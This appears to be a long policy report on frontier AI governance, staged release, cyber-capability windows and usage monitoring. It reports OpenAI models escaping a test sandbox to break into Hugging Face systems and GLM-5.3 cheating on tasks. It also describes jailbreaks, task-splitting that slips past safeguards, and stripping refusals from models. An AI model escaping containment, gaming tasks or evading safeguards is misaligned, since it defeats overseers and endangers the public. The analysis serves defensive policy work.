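A rule based on capability would target the danger most directly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no compute threshold. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba and MiniMax, which suggests some common ground with Chinese developers, although the report does not represent its contributors' official positions.

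Such a rule is hard to apply because somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A cheap first screen could help. Google DeepMind already uses general benchmarks and lighter versions of its danger tests to decide which models need a full assessment, and may also do this for models behind the frontier. Testing institutes could do the same for every notable open-weight release. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task on some of AISI's short cyber tasks. At that rate, running 70 tasks ten times would cost about $200, though harder tasks would cost more. If a model's weights are already public, screening would still come too late to prevent its release.

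Brundage and colleagues define frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best models. This currently includes the leading open-weight replicas, which trail by about two to eight months. But because the frontier keeps moving, a model can fall outside the definition and still be as dangerous as the frontier models of 18 months earlier.

A rule based on spending would easily identify large companies and cover all their models, including those trained with little compute. SB 53's revenue test already works partly this way. But in 2025 MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. A threshold low enough to include either of them might also include companies that train nothing dangerous.

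The number of users is a better guide than training compute to how many people a faulty product could harm. The European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold as posing a systemic risk, and it treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. But people can download model weights without registering, so this count can miss them, and a model with few users can still help an attacker.

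Combining these rules would catch more models than any one of them alone. A regulator could use compute and spending to identify the largest developers in advance, then screen other releases for capability. But requiring many more developers to run dangerous-capability tests also carries risks. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes how its models, running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests, escaped from an isolated environment and broke into systems at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A small developer with fewer security staff might be worse at containing such tests.

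### The White House Accord

The newest American arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers a small number of companies. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know which standards will apply.

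These audits could improve safety at companies with some of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI, because harm can occur even if a company never releases a model. They propose four levels of assurance, but the top two are not yet feasible. For now, they recommend the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the next level for those closest to the state of the art.

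Both levels require a company to give the auditor access to confidential records. The six companies have agreed to hire an auditor, but the reported list includes no Chinese developer. Amazon is not on the list either. It published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, two days before the White House announced the deadlines.

### Tests as a forecast

Frontier tests are also useful to people who have no control over the developers that catch up later. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill today, open-weight models will probably have it within months, and defenders can use that time to prepare. Only the leading developer has to test its model and publish the result for this to work, whereas restraint requires the cooperation of every capable developer.

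Recent experience supports this use of tests. Anyone who treated Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a forecast had about five months to act before Zhipu's open-weight model showed comparable skill. That gap is within AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag.

If the same lag follows OpenAI's announcement on 1 September, an open-weight model with Astra's hacking skill would appear between January and April 2027. The date is uncertain, because researchers usually count the lag from a model's release and AISI doesn't claim that followers will repeat every large jump. But a hospital or software company can plan around a range of a few months. OpenAI calls the lag a "defender's window" and wants governments to help defenders fix weaknesses before offensive skills become widely available.

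Testing frontier models won't reveal every danger in advance. A follower might train a specialised model, such as a biological design tool, in an area where the leading general models are weak. Leading developers can also misjudge their own models, as OpenAI did with the one that escaped. And publishing a result shows followers that the capability is possible, although they would usually learn this anyway when the model came out.

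Companies also need to keep testing after their competitor clauses allow them to relax their safeguards, and to publish the results promptly. Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months, which could be too slow when followers are four months behind. It promises extra reports on some models that only its staff use, but these cover just the risks from misaligned AI or automated research, so a new hacking skill would not trigger one. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview's abilities when its staff got access, the six extra weeks of warning would have lengthened a four-month preparation period by about a third.

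## How much time does staged release still buy?

Developers use staged release to give defenders time to act on a warning before attackers get the same tools. OpenAI tried it with GPT-2 in 2019, but other groups rebuilt the model before OpenAI had finished releasing it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to generate fake news, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on 5 November. Between stages, outside researchers studied how convincing GPT-2's text was, how extremists might use the model and whether software could detect its text.

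By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged release for their own models.

Two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience of language modelling, then published a replica of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model, and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, which it wasn't, and that a public copy would help people detect machine-written text. According to MIT Technology Review, Cohen also argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

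OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, to give other developers a full test case. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, so the last stage added little risk from more convincing text. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and accepted that motivated people could replicate such models without its help. The lack of strong evidence doesn't show whether the delay worked, because GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be much use to criminals.

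The window runs from the first demonstration of a capability until it becomes available without the original developer's consent. For GPT-2, it opened in February and closed six to nine months later, when the students published their model between August and November. The lag was shorter because it ended when the first group replicated the model in private. A window stays open after the lag ends only while everyone who has the capability withholds it, so a single publication or theft closes it.

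### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety. It therefore gave the model only to a group of large technology partners and more than 40 other organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), confirmed a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

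By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 400. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published how many flaws had reached each step.

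| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and that serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers wanted reports immediately, so the reported flaws include some that nobody had checked. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and maintainers were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written reports.

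The security writer Bruce Schneier found it strange that developers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also objected, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without details. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have installed the patches would help attackers. It also expected many more patches, since most maintainers were still early in the 90 days the industry normally allows them. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders still could not check how much safer the software had become.

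On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to everyone, 18 days after writing that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions ran without this fallback, according to Fortune (2026).

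Fable 5 did not end defenders' head start, because attackers still had to get past its filters. But the same filters applied to most defenders, so they got little of what the Glasswing partners had. Security professionals could apply to have some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic was adding partners to Glasswing. A small security team that neither applied nor joined Glasswing would first get a model of this kind without effective filters on the same day that attackers could download it.

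### How large was the jump?

The value of withholding Mythos Preview depends on how far ahead it was of models people could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

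Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

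This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender can fix a flaw without exploiting it. Withholding the model therefore withheld more help from attackers than from defenders. But a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks the model helped defenders mainly by reducing the time they wasted on false alarms.

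The jump also suggested a long window before open-weight models caught up. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, and open-weight models were four to seven months behind that trend. If open-weight models had stayed on their own trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, reaching its level between March and June 2027.

### When did the window close?

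Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu then published the weights under a licence with few restrictions. Maintainers needed an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found, so a delay of that length left no time to deliver the patch to users.

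Whether GLM-5.3 closed the window depends on what counts as matching Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models able to build complete exploits on their own "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. If the standard is the ability to build complete exploits unaided, the window lasted from 7 April until about the end of August, or 4.7 months.

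Two other measures give later or less certain dates.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Date of weights | Window, counted from 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can build complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 4.7 months |
| Level on Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 4.7 months, or still open |
| General ability, on the Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 6.9 months |

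Raschka includes only models that the public can use, so the general measure needs a substitute for Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 is a close one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was above Fable 5's level when Moonshot published its weights in November, 148 days after Fable 5's release.

On Epoch AI's cyber index, the answer depends on the date from which Barry counted GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, described the comparison models as "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. If Barry instead counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matched models from January or February, and the staged-release window was still open.

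The cyber and general dates differ partly because different companies led in each area. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the resulting skill as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Moonshot, by contrast, had removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro. A follower that concentrates on one skill can match the frontier in that skill months before anyone matches the frontier's general ability.

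Estimates of how much time staged release buys also depend on the choice of cyber test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5, but Epoch AI considers that benchmark close to its ceiling, so it can't separate the best models. Scores can also be misleading when a model breaks the rules. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that in separate tests it ignored instructions and cheated to reach correct answers.

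### What happened after GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold with little visible harm, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A run of disclosures of critical flaws followed in October, including one in the code-hosting software GitLab. Lambert largely kept to the original view, though nervously, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and many of the October reports came with fixes on the way.

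The quiet start to the autumn is weak evidence about what an April leak would have done. By September, defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and other models, a head start over attackers that they would not have had in April. The October surge is also hard to interpret, because a disclosure may mean that a defender found the flaw first. Counts of successful attacks that used AI-built exploits would be more informative, but victims often don't know how an attacker got in.

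### Comparing the window with the time defences take

Let L be the number of months before followers make a capability freely available, and D the number of months a defender needs to put a defence in place. If both start at the first demonstration, protection is complete only if

D < L

and otherwise the defender is exposed for D − L months.

D includes every step from finding the flaw to installing the patch. Suppose a company takes a month to find a flaw, a month to check and report it, half a month to write the patch and a month and a half to get it to users. D is then four months, three weeks shorter than a window of 4.7 months. A company that got access to the model two months late would finish nearly six weeks after the window closed.

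| Example | D | Months exposed if L = 3 | Months exposed if L = 5 | Months exposed if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company server | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital equipment | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

With these illustrative values of D, a longer window makes no difference to the browser, which was already safe. It fully protects the server once L passes four months. The hospital stays exposed in every case, although each extra month of withholding shortens its exposure by a month.

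D also depends on how many flaws still need patching. If maintainers took from 7 April to 22 May to patch 75 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had found, they were fixing about 50 a month. At that rate, the 530 reported flaws would take more than ten months to patch. Anthropic estimated that its scans had turned up nearly 3,900 real flaws of that severity, and patching them all before the end of August would have required about 830 a month. The rate probably rose after May, as Anthropic expected, but reaching 830 would have taken an almost seventeenfold increase. In June Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patches.

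Attackers can also learn from the fix. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its public code before the updated browser reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious website was enough to let the attacker copy files from the user's computer. Writing a fix therefore doesn't end D, and publishing one can put users at more risk until they receive it.

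### How much does withholding add?

A developer that withholds a model hopes to make L longer. Whether it succeeds depends on whether followers need the model's outputs. Suppose one follower needs c months of access to the model to reproduce a capability, while another can develop it independently in a months. If the developer withholds the model for w months, then

L = min(a, w + c)

because the window closes when the faster of the two publishes. The table assumes that c is three months and a is seven.

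| Months withheld (w) | Follower that needs the outputs | Independent follower | Window (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

Each month of withholding lengthens the window by a month until w reaches four. After that, the independent follower determines when the window ends, and further withholding only deprives honest users of the model. If every follower is independent, even the first month of withholding adds nothing to L. Withholding can still help defenders, because attackers could otherwise use the new model as soon as it went on sale if its safeguards failed.

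Anthropic's restriction seems to have done little to delay Zhipu, which announced GLM-5.3 only 66 days after Fable 5 came out with filters on hacking and distillation requests. Zhipu says it kept GLM-5.2's base model and made every improvement in post-training, the stage where a follower would use another model's answers. If Zhipu copied GPT-5.5, as the federal agencies allege, the relevant w is OpenAI's, not Anthropic's, because OpenAI had put that model on sale in April. One company can't lengthen the window much when a competitor sells access to a model nearly as good.

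According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu also disputes the purpose of withholding. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not only the customers of a few closed developers. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing's small membership, but published weights give attackers the same tools on the same day. Admitting more defenders to Glasswing during the window would address much of Zhipu's objection, though every new member adds to the risk of a leak.

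On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security than the one Mythos Preview defeated in April, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for the test, so customers can't simply buy this performance. Defenders now have another window in which they must prepare for open-weight models with these skills, while many of them are still installing patches for flaws found since April.

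### Weaknesses in cryptography

A harder version of the same problem arose in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI restricted specific discoveries. Through their AI research, the companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, messages and software updates, and they told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies did not announce a pause. They said that they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks,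 and saw no immediate threat to the public.

The case for withholding details is strong when the repair is slow. Replacing a widely used cryptographic method can mean changing browsers, servers, bank cards and devices that nobody has updated for years. If that takes five years, D is 60 months, and publishing the details on the first day would leave almost everyone exposed for most of that time. Withholding is also reversible, since the companies can publish later but can't undo publication.

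However, a mathematical discovery may be easier to reproduce than a model. A follower needs only a model good enough to find the same weakness, without the original model's outputs or weights, and a reason to look for it, which the public statement provides. In response to the announcements, Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail and found that the best was about three months behind on general ability. That isn't a forecast of when an open-weight model will find these weaknesses, because the companies may have used stronger models that they have not released.

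The number of capable groups also matters. Suppose each group outside the two companies has an independent 5% chance each month of finding the same weakness. The chance that none of them finds it within a year is 16% with three groups (0.95³⁶) and 0.2% with ten. The 5% is a guess, but secrecy among a few companies becomes less reliable as more organisations become able to do the same research.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, a foreign government might find the next one first and tell nobody.

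That argument is stronger against a pause than against keeping details secret temporarily. The companies can keep an attack method confidential and still tell the people who maintain the affected systems what to replace. If the companies don't tell them, the maintainers can't start, and the months of secrecy don't count towards D. How well the current restrictions work therefore depends on how many maintainers the companies and the government have told, and neither has made that number public.

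## What can usage monitoring see once models run elsewhere?

After a model goes on sale, its provider can still watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the users they catch, who range from romance scammers to state security services. But neither company can see the requests someone makes to an open-weight model running on a private machine.

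### How a provider watches its customers

Classifiers screen exchanges first, and can block them or flag them for review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in May in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines, so the text alone wasn't enough to tell whether the project was dangerous. Anthropic investigated further partly because the research was to take place at a military institute.

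Investigators then examine the account as well as the conversation. Throwaway email addresses and connections through known proxy servers can link accounts that seem unrelated. In the chikungunya case, investigators found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that keeps no record of what customers write.

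When an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity, and it bans users who don't provide it. It uses what it learns from each investigation to improve its classifiers, and shares some findings with governments and other AI companies. It also receives outside tips, including one from OpenAI that led it to an operator mass-producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya.

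Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it isn't a count of dangerous users. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so just over a tenth of appeals succeeded. This isn't a reliable error rate for all bans, because the number of appeals was under 4% of the number of bans and people who appeal may differ from those who don't.

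The threat reports describe a few notable operations in detail. Anthropic's September report includes these four.

| Operation | What Anthropic found | What lay outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Dating-app studio in China | Over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people within two weeks | Other companies' models, which suggested replies and made pictures |
| Lone hacker targeting European political groups | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations | The customers' access keys that the hacker had stolen and used as cover |
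| Weapons team in northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket, which the team test-fired, apparently without success | A simulation toolkit that the team could run offline |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The finished system, which runs on local machines |

Monitoring can also expose people who hardly use AI to produce the material they publish. In October OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Russian operatives who ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of the centre's output was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But the operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo,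 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). OpenAI could learn this only because the operatives wrote the updates on a service that it monitors.

Providers also miss some misuse on their own servers. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the job into small, harmless-looking tasks. Each conversation in the dating apps looked like ordinary role play, and nothing in it revealed that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to humans.

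### Where do blocked users go?

A user who wants to avoid monitoring can choose a provider that monitors less, rent a server to run an open-weight model, or run the model at home. With each successive option, fewer people can see what the user is doing.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the requests | Who knows the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer's service | The developer | The developer |
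| Company that hosts an open-weight model and sells its answers | The host, if it looks | The host |
| Rented server | Normally only the user | The cloud company |
| The user's own machine | Only the user | Nobody, except perhaps the hardware seller |

Switching providers takes the least effort. The operators of the biology platform built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned their accounts in May, but they regained access within days. They later tested a new version of their platform with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if those prompts reached Claude. This is the best public evidence that a refusal can redirect users instead of stopping them.

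Other users settle for a weaker model from the same company. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all with two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic sees this as a partial success, since the weak models gave mostly clerical help. The filters would achieve less if the researcher could switch to an open-weight model that was good at biology and had no filters.

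Renting a server is a bigger step. When CAISI assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Zhipu never received the test requests. Criminals could do the same, but there is very little public evidence that any have. A Russian drone team in Anthropic's report rented a graphics processor to train models while using Claude to write code. This shows that a small group can rent the hardware, but the team wasn't using it to escape a ban.

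Other cases also suggest local use. Mali's surveillance platform relies on a language model on the client's own computers, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the platform. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for jamming radar also ran a separate model on an internal network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote that colleagues were experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, a claim OpenAI could not confirm.

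In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag on several websites, mostly on posts that hardly anyone had viewed. The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but it is unclear whether another model helped plan it instead. The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and those people may have planned it without a model.

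Of these cases, only the biology platform clearly shows people changing models because a safeguard got in their way. The Malian and Chinese military users had local models alongside Claude, probably because their work was secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that more of the people the company banned seemed to be using several models, but that isn't evidence that the bans were the reason. These companies learned about local models only from people who also used Claude or ChatGPT, so a user who had always worked locally would be very unlikely to appear in their reports.

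### What does a fall in detections mean?

This blind spot also makes trends hard to interpret. The number of people a provider detects is

detections = M × v × d

where M is the number of people misusing AI, v is the share of them who use monitored services, and d is the share of those whom the provider catches. In the following example, detections halve for three different reasons.

| What changed | People misusing AI (M) | Share on monitored services (v) | Share caught (d) | Detections |
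|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 400 |
| Misuse falls | 500 | 80% | 50% | 200 |
| Users move elsewhere | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| Users hide better | 1,000 | 80% | 25% | 200 |

The provider sees only the last column. Misuse could grow while detections fall. For example, if 1,600 people misused AI and only 40% of them used monitored services, the provider would detect 320, a fifth fewer than at the start. The most careful misusers probably leave monitored services first, so those who remain are not representative of the rest.

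Anthropic's results for its strongest models are hard to interpret. Only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved Fable or Mythos, and that was a case of copying. The models' stronger safeguards may well explain this. But Fable was on sale for less than three of the nine months covered, only selected organisations had access to Mythos, and the bird flu researcher's choice of models suggests that some users avoid the best-protected ones.

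Counting attacks instead of accounts avoids part of this problem. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites a list of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help. Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs, keeps the list. Such a list can include an attacker who used a local model, if investigators learn that they did. But prosecutions come months or years after the events, and the list can't include plots that nobody uncovers.

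### Do replicas refuse dangerous requests?

When a provider can't monitor a user, the only safeguards left are those in the model itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested how well these work in an open-weight replica. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

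When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks, each of which could run to 300 steps. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

CAISI ran the American models with their providers' filters on, and GLM-5.2 without any filters Zhipu might use on its own service. The comparison therefore shows what users of each model can get, but not which developer better trained its model to refuse.

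*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for one open-weight family, DeepSeek. A group led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, with and without jailbreaks. Claude models were the safest overall, and DeepSeek's models matched or came close to OpenAI's GPT models. Google's closed Gemini models were less consistent under attack. Meta's open-weight Llama models were good at refusing direct harmful requests but were much easier to jailbreak.

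Hadley's pilot study also found that whether a model was open or closed didn't reliably indicate how safe it was. The study graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Models complied with 17% of technical requests when the stated purpose was harmful, but 42% when the same requests came with a research purpose. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on Hadley's list and allowed no follow-up questions.

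These studies don't contradict one another, because they tested different models on different subjects. They all show that a replica can be good at refusing obviously harmful requests. GLM-5.2's weakness was in requests that a security researcher might also make. A closed provider has trouble with those too, but it can look at who is asking and what else the account has done.

### Do refusals survive copying and further training?

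Anthropic says its safeguards don't transfer when another developer distils Claude. That is certainly true of the filters on its servers, which aren't part of the model. A model trained on Claude's outputs could learn to refuse if those outputs included refusals, but a developer who wants useful answers has good reason to remove them. MiniMax did well in Hadley's pilot even though Anthropic accuses it of copying Claude on a huge scale. Its model may have learned some of Claude's caution, or MiniMax may have done its own safety training.

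Anthropic also says it found in its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. It attributes this to the distilled model learning general reasoning, which can be applied to any subject. If so, a provider can't keep hazardous skills out of a replica just by blocking hazardous questions. Anthropic gives no figures for this result, and it has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous.

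Ordinary further training can weaken safeguards by accident. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than the standard V3.2 on several measures. A developer that trains an open-weight model to code better therefore can't assume it will refuse harmful requests as often as the original.

People can also remove a model's refusals deliberately. Hadley's pilot included two downloadable models that outsiders had altered this way, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks. Still, because users can do it, tests of an unaltered model show only the minimum that a determined user can get. Hadley wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before they publish weights, and to publish the results. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that had included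 such a test.

### Can developers make safeguards last?

Refusals are fragile because the model still has the knowledge it withholds. A developer can instead filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with weapons-relevant biology text, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models largely failed to learn the missing material even after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of it. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects.

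That is far more durable than a refusal, but the filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. A well-funded group could also train on far more than 300 million tokens. DeepSeek used about 14 times as many to train its small reasoning models.

Filtering has been less effective against hacking skills. In Moonshot's own test, it only slightly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, though this is one company's result for one model. Exploit writing draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer will remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Knowledge about particular pathogens is probably easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs, so filtering looks more promising for biology than for cyberattacks.

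### Hosts, cloud companies and very large models

The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so most users would have to rely on a company that could monitor them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires three servers with eight H100s each. Renting those costs about $72 an hour, or $52,000 a month. A small group could afford a few days, but it would normally have to open an account with a cloud company. It could also pay to use the model through a company that already hosts it.

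A company that hosts a model and sells its outputs could monitor usage much as OpenAI does, because it receives every request and can run classifiers, compare accounts and close accounts. A cloud company that rents out whole servers usually knows only who is paying, how many chips they use and how much data they transfer. It could ask large customers what they intend to run, but couldn't easily check what they said without inspecting their work.

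Hadley argues that hosts in particular should check customers who run stripped models (those with their refusals removed) at scale. But users can move between hosts just as they move between developers. Hadley's worst case is a host in a permissive country that offers a powerful stripped model to anyone with an account. The checks would cover most misuse only if there were few such hosts or governments could restrain them.

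The need for big machines also gives only temporary protection. Epoch AI has estimated how far large and small open-weight models trail the frontier, and its estimates imply that a capability could move from rented servers to home computers two to eight months after it appears in open weights. Hosts and cloud companies would then no longer see how it is used, although running thousands of copies would still require a lot of hardware.

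### Customer checks and their cost in privacy

Identity checks would make it harder for banned customers to return and would help investigators connect new accounts with old ones. The biology platform's operators came back under new identities, some of them on ordinary consumer subscriptions. Anthropic now argues that advanced biology tools are safe to offer only to approved users, because a classifier can't tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher who asks the same question.

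Determined criminals can often get around such checks. The hacker who attacked European political groups used stolen keys, so the activity seemed to come from real customers. Another group set up fake verification pages that sent victims through a genuine identity check, then took over the verified session. These checks would probably work better against casual offenders than against state agencies.

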